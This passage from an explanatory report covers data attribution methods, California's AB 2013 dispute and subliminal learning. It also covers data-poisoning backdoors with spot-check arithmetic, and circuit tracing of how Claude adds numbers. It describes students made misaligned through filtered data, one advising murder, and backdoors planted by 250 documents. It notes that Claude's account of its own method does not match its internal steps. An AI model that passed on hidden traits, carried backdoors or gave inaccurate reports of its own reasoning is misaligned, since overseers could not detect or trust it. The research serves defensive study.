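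A program with one parameter shows that this can work well. It predicts the same number, θ, in every case, and its loss on a value x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². Training it on 100 values that average 3 gives θ = 3. Suppose one of these values, z, is 6, and t is 4. The gradient is θ − x, which gives −3 for z and −1 for t, and H is 1. The influence is −(−1 × −3) = −3, so removing z should raise the loss on t by 3/100, or 0.03. If we retrain the program without the 6, θ falls to 294/99, or about 2.97, and the loss on t rises by 0.0308.

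The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 10²¹ entries, and researchers use approximations that take less computation or leave the Hessian out. A separate gradient for each document would mean 3.2 billion lists of 32 billion numbers. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for training data of this size, which is one reason they matched text instead. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss and that the change to the data is small. The one-parameter program meets the first condition exactly, but a neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape.

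### Families of methods that disagree

If the approximations all measured the same thing, different methods would pick out similar documents. Schoenegger and Roth tested this with 12 methods from four families. The first family compares gradients, as influence functions do. The second compares the model's internal representations of two texts. The third uses a separate model to turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The fourth, which includes BM25, counts shared words.

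They adapted seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, producing 35 models. For each one, they compared the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen training documents. In one test, they used the scores from one method to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between the word-counting methods and the methods based on meaning.

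Full rankings agreed even less. Rankings from gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings from similarity of meaning, and Schoenegger and Roth found only moderate agreement even within a family. The pattern was similar across all seven models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

They read some of the selected documents and found reasons for the disagreement. BM25 often chose documents that repeated the same standard instructions, because these share many words. Gradients and similarity of meaning more often grouped documents that called for the same kind of response. Some of these groups were odd, combining examples of a model refusing an unsafe request with examples that give its knowledge cutoff date.

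The study did not measure which methods are accurate, and two methods that agree may both be wrong. But it does show that describing documents as "the most influential" is incomplete without naming the method used to identify them. A developer or a litigant can choose among methods, just as credit bureaus could choose among explanations of a refusal. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

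Berdoz and colleagues' results suggest that the best family of methods may depend on the question. They trained one small language model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary books, had each generate text, and used several methods to find the most influential training passages. They then trained the model for one more small step on those passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. Matching words with BM25 worked very well for facts. For the Wikipedia model, BM25's top-ranked passage changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their own gradient method, 4% for an earlier gradient method called TrackStar, and 2% for a random passage. For the literary model, where the influence was more a matter of style, the top 20 passages from BM25 changed the probability by 104%, compared with 471% for those from their own method and 43% for 20 random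 passages.

This test resembles the method that does best on it, since both involve taking small training steps and looking for large changes. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also applied the causal criterion itself. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages, retrained the literary model from scratch, and found that its loss on the generated text rose most when their method had chosen the passages. They could do this for only four generated texts, on a model trained on 2 million tokens.

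### Predictions that retraining confirmed

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that attribution can predict the effect of retraining. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on an equal mix of web text and invented arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. By a third of the way through training, the larger model could solve all 200 test problems of this unseen type, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

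Lee and colleagues used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the training steps to calculate how slightly changing the weight given to each 512-token block would have altered the loss on the test problems. To check the predictions, they removed sets of blocks, retrained the model, and compared the order of the predicted changes in loss with the order of the actual changes. A score of 1 means the orders were identical, and 0 means they matched no better than chance.

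Over short stretches of 100 training steps, the larger model's median score was at least 0.99 at three of the four points tested and at least 0.86 at the fourth, so the calculation predicted almost perfectly which removals would do the most harm. A simpler method, which compared gradients at one moment and ignored the steps in between, scored close to 0.

The success did not extend to a whole training run. For the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but the predictions scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, not clearly better than chance. Short stretches start from a partly trained model, so they can show what a block did in the next hundred steps but not what it contributed to the finished model.

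When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks with a different random seed, number of examples per step or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the new ranking of blocks by importance was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The instruction "Remove the document, retrain, and see whether the output changes" is therefore incomplete, because the answer depends on which random choices the new run repeats. A court that wants to know whether a particular book affected a particular model needs an answer about the run that produced that model, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs an answer that will hold in other runs.

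Results were more stable for kinds of data than for individual blocks. Lee and colleagues divided the arithmetic data into four kinds and continued training the larger model from the point where it was starting to learn the skill, leaving out one kind at a time. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks, for comparison | 148 |
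| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Arithmetic written as computer code | 139 |
| Arithmetic described in sentences | 144 |

This experiment applies the causal criterion directly, and the effect of the worked examples is clear. Some of that effect may come from their format, which matches the test's, so the model may have lost the form of the answer as well as the skill. The largest OLMo 2 model is about 200 times as big as this one and was trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens, so researchers could repeat the experiment at that scale for only very few kinds of data.

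Attribution can also fail because the document is the wrong unit. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to find the sources of offensive language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced the offensive output by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores did not distinguish offensive passages from common words or from isolated odd words in harmless text. Once the researchers separated these and penalised short stretches amounting to 2% of the tokens, offensive output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

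Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a document, giving it more weight, and replacing one data mixture with another are different changes, so evidence about the effect of one does not establish the effects of the others. A document that was vital early in training might add nothing if the model was later trained on more documents like it.

### What the law asks for

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, though neither requires a release like Ai2's. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system.

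Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics in the Californian law. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, explain their purpose, and state what kinds of data they contain and roughly how many items. It must say whether it bought or licensed them and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also report any cleaning of the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It does not expressly require a list of individual works.

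OpenAI's filing shows how little a developer may disclose under these headings. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: publicly available material from the internet, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI, which makes Grok, also named only broad groups. Anthropic was working to comply as well, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the campaign group CAIDP.

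Orr (2026) mainly complains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these filings are too vague to use. Copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's filing whether their work is in the data, and the statements offer no way to compare how different datasets might affect different groups of people. Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's term "transparency theater" for this kind of compliance. Several researchers and organisations made a related argument to the court now considering the Californian law. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they wrote that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where the model saw a test's questions during training.

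Searching the full data could settle many such questions that a summary can't. If a developer reports that its data includes copyrighted books, a novelist still doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. Orr also objects that even a complete release would list the contents without explaining why the developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know how these programs decide which pages to fetch. Research on such programs suggests that their rules can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. Orr's objection is close to Kroll's view that an overseer should demand the reasons for a design. Searching all 3.2 billion documents might not reveal those reasons.

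### Trade secrets and the fight over AB 2013

xAI sued California in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later brief it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. It also claims that the law is too vague, that it takes the company's property without compensation, and that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

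California answers that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes a filing in which the state's attorney general described the summaries as "important factual information" that helps consumers choose between products. That would make them commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly.

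Vaguer summaries weaken xAI's claim that they give away secrets, but they also give consumers less help in choosing. If California required enough detail to be useful, xAI's argument would be much stronger. Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

So far the law stands. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it for xAI while the case continues, because the company had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The decision will cover only the temporary suspension, since no court has finally ruled on the constitutional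 claims. As an analysis in Lawfare points out, it could still affect other laws that require AI companies to disclose information, because it may show how strictly judges will examine them.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has asked for money to do so. The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

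Enforcement is difficult for the same reason as any other check on a description, because somebody has to compare the description with the thing described. A copyright case against Meta shows the problem when that comparison can't be made. Meta had to identify the magazines it used for training and listed nine issues from a period of 17 years. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found so low a number "rather fanciful". The judge may well be right, but nobody can tell from an implausible total which issues are missing.

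A developer could allow such a check without publishing its data. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any language model if the company running it has the complete training data. A court could therefore order a company to build the same kind of index on its own computers and search it for passages from the magazines. The company would reveal only whether the passages are there. The plaintiffs would still have to trust that the index covers everything the model learned from, so a company would ideally publish a cryptographic commitment to its training data before any dispute begins. Even then, finding a magazine in the index would prove that Meta used it for training but not that it changed anything the model writes.

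## Number sequences that passed on a preference: training data whose effect cannot be read from it

Developers also inspect training data before using it, to remove material that could make a model harmful. Automatic filters do most of the inspection, and people can check samples of what remains. The criterion behind this practice is that a model is safe to train if every document in its training data looks harmless.

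Data that passed such a check and still changed a model's behaviour would show that the criterion is wrong. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues produced such data in *Subliminal Learning*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

### A preference for owls

Cloud and colleagues started with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. In a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation), they told one copy, the *teacher*, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and used a program to discard every answer that was not a plain list of whole numbers below 1,000. They then trained a *student*, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, ten times over.

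The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions, many times each. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% after it. The results were similar for other animals and several kinds of tree.

Training a control student on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano had written without the owl prompt hardly changed its preferences, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model prefer owls. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the owl teacher's numbers among its answers, which shows that the effect depended mainly on the order and context of the numbers, not on a few numbers that stand for owls.

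They also looked for the preference in the data by asking other language models to judge the number lists and by putting many lists into the prompt of an untrained model to see whether it would pick up the preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that none of these checks detected it.

The effect was strongest with numbers, but it also appeared with more realistic text. In one version, the teacher wrote short computer programs, and a language model removed any with even a subtle reference to the animal. In another, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. Earlier training on insecure code had made this teacher broadly *misaligned*, so that it sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The researchers kept only solutions that were correct and that a judging model found harmless, but the students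 trained on them still became misaligned.

The misaligned teacher also wrote numbers, and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. The headline of Hughes's news report on the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, comes from a student's advice.

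The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they started training from the same parameters. If the numbers had contained a message about owls that any capable reader could decode, other models should have picked it up too.

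### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss L, for example its error on a task where the right answer is "owl". The student then takes one sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. The theorem states that

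(student's step) · (teacher's step) ≥ 0,

where the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The student never moves away from the teacher, and unless the product is exactly 0, its step also lowers L. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. It outputs an owl score of a + b and a number score of b − 3a, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to raise its owl score increases each parameter by 0.1, which raises the owl score to 0.2 and lowers the number score to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

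The student also starts at 0 and is trained only on the number score of −0.2. Gradient descent changes a three times as much as b, because a has three times the effect on this score. The step that reaches −0.2 sets a to 0.06 and b to −0.02. The student's owl score is now 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, a fifth of the teacher's preference, without any training on owls.

In this model, a step that raises the owl score lowers the number score, and a step that lowers the number score raises the owl score. If the two scores had risen and fallen together instead, the teacher's number score would have gone up, the student would have raised its own, and the student's owl score would still have risen. The link acts once in the teacher and once in the student, so the result depends on the square of the link's strength, which can't be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the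 same structure for neural networks whose two sets of outputs share their inner layers.

This guarantee does not hold for a student with different wiring. If the student's number score were 3a + b, imitating the teacher's −0.2 would set a to −0.06 and b to −0.02. Its owl score would then fall to −0.08, so the same training data would weaken its preference for owls.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's step but not its size, which might be negligible. It assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a training step, whereas the owl teacher was only given an instruction. It also covers only one step, and real training takes many. After the first step, the student's parameters are no longer the shared ones, so later steps could in principle undo the change.

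Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used an experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues to test what happens over many training steps. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs receive no training. A student with the same initial parameters then learns to copy only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

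The student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but the average alignment was only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. So a very weak alignment, repeated over a whole training run, was enough to transmit the skill. To remove it cleanly, the researchers had to know which skill to look for, and a developer screening unfamiliar data does not know that.

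### What the numbers carry

Researchers have since repeated the owl experiment in models that anyone can download, with uneven results. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe, however, got a Llama 3.1 model to name the target animal almost every time.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

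The title of their paper overstates the result, however, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. Either way, a developer can't rely on this fragility, because LoRA is a common way to adapt models.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give the most detailed account of what the student learns. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's representations to change its behaviour in a particular way. For each animal, they computed one by subtracting the model's average representation under a neutral prompt from its average under a prompt such as "You love cats." When they removed this vector's direction from the teacher's representations as it wrote its numbers, the student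 acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher that had no such prompt did transfer the preference. They also found that training had given the student a very similar vector.

This account explains why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the model favour those animals, and neither did training on the corresponding numbers. The account also suggests why the base model matters. A vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also changes unrelated outputs in ways that depend on that model's parameters. A student with the same parameters can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

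Hadley and Gultepe's results support the idea that the disturbance has no meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If associations like this carried the preference, random noise in the model's parameters should weaken the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove noise is the only carrier.

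A simple count of the numbers sometimes reveals part of the signal. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An inspector could notice that the frequencies are unusual by comparing them with those of an unbiased model, but could not tell from them that the student will come to prefer elephants.

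Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
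| Pythia models with the same initial parameters but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Even the last row is well above chance, so using a teacher from another family reduces the risk without removing it. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to models with a shared start. The models were small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

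The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher was trained to count letters, and a student was then trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's animal or colour, even when the teacher's attitude towards it was strongly negative.

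A teacher may not even be necessary. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers counted towards the loss. An inspector reading these lists would find nothing unusual, even in the frequencies, because the selection took place in the training program.

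### A few documents among billions

In these experiments, the student models learned from thousands of examples of the same kind. Nobody has shown that a few number lists scattered through ordinary text would have such an effect, though researchers have found that a handful of deliberately harmful documents can change a model's behavior.

*Data poisoning* means planting documents in training data to change what a model learns. It can create a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant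 Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, from roughly 6 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. When it worked, the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It worked in the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

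The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple and not very dangerous behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, nor did they test models as large as the biggest OLMo 2, which learned from about 18 times as many tokens as their largest model.

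If 250 documents were enough there too, spot checks would be almost useless. Suppose an inspector reads n of OLMo 2's 3.164 billion documents, chosen at random. The chance of missing all 250 poisoned ones is very nearly

(1 − n / 3,164,000,000)²⁵⁰.

For an even chance of including at least one, this must equal 0.5, which gives n ≈ 8.8 million. Reading that many documents at one minute each would take 73 years of full-time work. A 95% chance requires about 38 million documents, or 314 years. A sample of 10,000 documents, which would take a month to read full-time, has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of including at least one.

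A clean sample supports only a weak conclusion about the rest of the data. If 10,000 random documents contain nothing harmful, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful. In OLMo 2's data, that still allows for up to 950,000 harmful documents. Spot checks work well for estimating what proportion of a large collection is harmful, but they are of little use when a few hundred harmful documents matter regardless of the collection's size.

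The inspector must also be able to recognise a poisoned document. An inspector who recognises half of them needs a sample of about 17.5 million documents for the same even chance of finding one. If nobody can recognise them, as with the owl numbers, no sample is large enough.

An automatic filter avoids the sampling problem by checking every document, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, people would have to sort through about 3.2 million false alarms to find at most 250 poisoned documents. Deleting everything flagged would lose only 0.1% of the data, but it would help only if the filter had flagged the poisoned documents, and a list of numbers contains nothing that a filter for harmful content is designed to detect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still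 make a model misaligned.

### What screening and other checks can do

Screening is still worthwhile, because a lot of harmful text is recognisable. Matlin and colleagues describe a large drop in offensive output from well-aimed screening. But a filter that removes abusive pages can miss other dangers, so text that passes it is not necessarily safe.

Records of where data came from can help when inspecting the data does not. An inspector would have learned more from a note that a copy of GPT-4.1 nano wrote the number lists under a prompt about loving owls than from the lists themselves. With such records, a developer could refuse data from any model known to have an unwanted trait, and be especially careful when that model shares a base with the one in training. Cloud and colleagues likewise recommend that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and their data as well as their behaviour.

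A record of where training data came from is only as useful as what people know about that source. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that expressed a preference in the opening lines and others on documents that expressed it at the end. Both groups were about equally biased when tested, but the teachers trained on the opening-line documents passed on much less of the preference. A developer who knew only a teacher's test result could not have predicted this difference. The source of text from the public web is even harder to assess, because a page's address does not show whether a person or a model wrote it, or who has changed it since.

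Another option is to use a model to look for the preference in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called SALVE that approximately recovers the teacher's hidden prompt from the data the teacher generated. The preference is therefore sometimes hidden only from human readers and simple checks. But SALVE recovered the prompt just as well from data that had barely changed the student's behaviour, so it can detect a trait in the data without showing whether training on that data will transmit it.

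The developer can also train the model and test it directly, which is how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. This doesn't require understanding the data, but the tester has to ask the right question in the right setting. Cloud and colleagues asked about animals because they had chosen the owl themselves, while a developer with unfamiliar data would not know which traits to test for. A tester who left out the system prompt would have seen little sign of the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' student, and one who never typed the trigger would have seen only normal text from a backdoored model. To find out how often testers miss such behavior, researchers have to give them models in which someone has deliberately hidden an aim.

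## How Claude adds 36 and 59: judging an account of a model's internal steps

When code, training data and tests do not show what rule a model follows, researchers can study its parameters to work out which steps turn an input into an output. They call this *mechanistic interpretability*. An account of the steps must be faithful, meaning that it describes the steps the model actually takes and not just steps that would give the same answer.

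Addition is a good test case because different methods give the same result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They concluded that it combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it adds the numbers, the model describes the method taught in schools.

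### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model such as Claude processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* moves information between token positions, and a block of *neurons* then transforms the information at each position. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds the results, and becomes active if the total is high enough.

A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a researcher can't follow the calculation just by labelling each neuron with one concept. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

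Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with values (1, 0) for Canada, (0, 1) for cheese and (1, 1) for chess. This works as long as texts rarely mention Canada and cheese together, since that combination would look like chess. A researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it respond to both Canada and chess. To tell the concepts apart, the researcher has to combine the two values. The first minus the second is positive only for Canada, the second minus the first is positive only for cheese, and the sum minus 1 is positive only for chess.

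Each of these three combinations is a *feature*, a readable unit that researchers recover from several neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda report in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that real features typically combine extremely many neurons, so tracing a calculation from neuron to neuron produces an unmanageably large diagram.

### A readable substitute for part of the model

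Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the blocks of neurons with something easier to read. Their method has five steps:

1. **Train a substitute.** They trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of Claude's blocks of neurons using features. The training penalised both errors and active features, so the substitute learned to use only a few features at a time. The largest version had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
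2. **Correct it for one prompt.** On the prompt they wanted to study, they added back whatever the substitute got wrong, as fixed numbers. They also froze attention, so that it moved information exactly as the original model had on that prompt.
3. **Draw a graph.** Its points are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the corrections. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first one's activity multiplied by the connection between them, so an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 give an arrow of strength 1. The arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input.
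4. **Prune and label.** A program removes the points that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then look at texts on which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group features that do the same job.
5. **Intervene.** They change a group of features inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

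After the second step, the corrected substitute gives the same output as the model, but this is not evidence that the two compute it in the same way. The functions x² and x + 6 both give 9 when x is 3, and somebody could have chosen the 6 as a correction to make them match. When x is 4, the first gives 16 and the second gives 10. The fifth step is necessary because a difference in the process may appear only when something changes.

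### Two routes to 95

The researchers gave Claude the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew the graph for its answer, 95. The graph has features for the two numbers, their last digits and their approximate sizes, and the calculation runs along parallel paths.

One path works out the last digit. The features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate another feature that responds to this pair of endings, which promotes sums that end in 5. Another path combines the approximate sizes of the two numbers and activates features for a sum near 92, with help from a path of intermediate precision. Together, the last digit and approximate size determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5. If the sum is from 88 to 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

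The network needs features for particular pairs of digits because no feature can go directly from two numbers to their sum. A single feature that detected every pair with a sum of 5, for example, would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Such a feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two totals both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well. The same limit applies to Claude's own neurons.

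To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Claude confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the original tens digit. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size path and left the last-digit path alone. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

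They also looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections among the features active on these sums fitted the same pattern, and almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

### The model's explanation of itself

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't match the graph. The paper suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written but learned to do addition by predicting the answers, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

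Claude's answer of 98 is consistent with its explanation, because someone who used the school method but misread the 6 as a 9 would add 9 and 9 to get 18, carry the one, and also get 98. The model's internal features are better evidence against the explanation. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits, so disrupting the last digits should disrupt the rest of the calculation. But when the last digits were disrupted in Claude, the features for a sum near 92 mostly did not change.

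One unfaithful explanation does not mean that models can never report on themselves. An October 2025 paper by Lindsey, listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence of introspection. In some cases, a model could name a concept after researchers had added that concept's steering vector to the model's representations. When a model writes out its working before it answers, the written steps also become part of the input for the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. If Claude had written "carry the one" first, the carrying might have been part of the process.

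### How closely the graph matches the model

The intervention tests support the graph for 36 + 59, but the method is less dependable in general. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks of neurons in a small 18-layer research model with the substitute, without corrections. The most likely next token then matched the original model's in 50% of cases. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

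Small drops in performance from using a substitute can also be more serious than they look. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, discussed *sparse autoencoders*, a related tool that rebuilds a model's representations from features. He reported that putting one into a single layer usually made the model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often overlooked this because they reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale. On that scale, an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but the first takes far more training to undo.

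With the corrections added, the substitute's output matches the model's exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two respond to interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they made the same change in both, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences then grew from layer to layer. Larger substitutes were easier to read and reproduced the model's activity more accurately, but their responses to interventions were slightly less faithful. A researcher who makes a substitute easier to read may therefore not notice that it has become less faithful.

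Because the method freezes attention, the graphs also can't show why the model moved information between tokens, only what information it moved. In another example, a related 18-layer model was given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and correctly added "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered by directing attention, which the graph can't show.

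Even a good graph takes a person considerable effort to interpret. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarises the research, the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so a successful explanation of 36 + 59 is weak evidence that the next prompt can be explained.

### Different accounts that pass the same tests

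Suppose the tests had all gone perfectly. The account might still not be the only one that passes. A small invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

- p is a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- q is b − a, or 0 if that is negative
- r is a + b
- s is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

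The network answers "yes" if p + q + r − 2s is more than ½.

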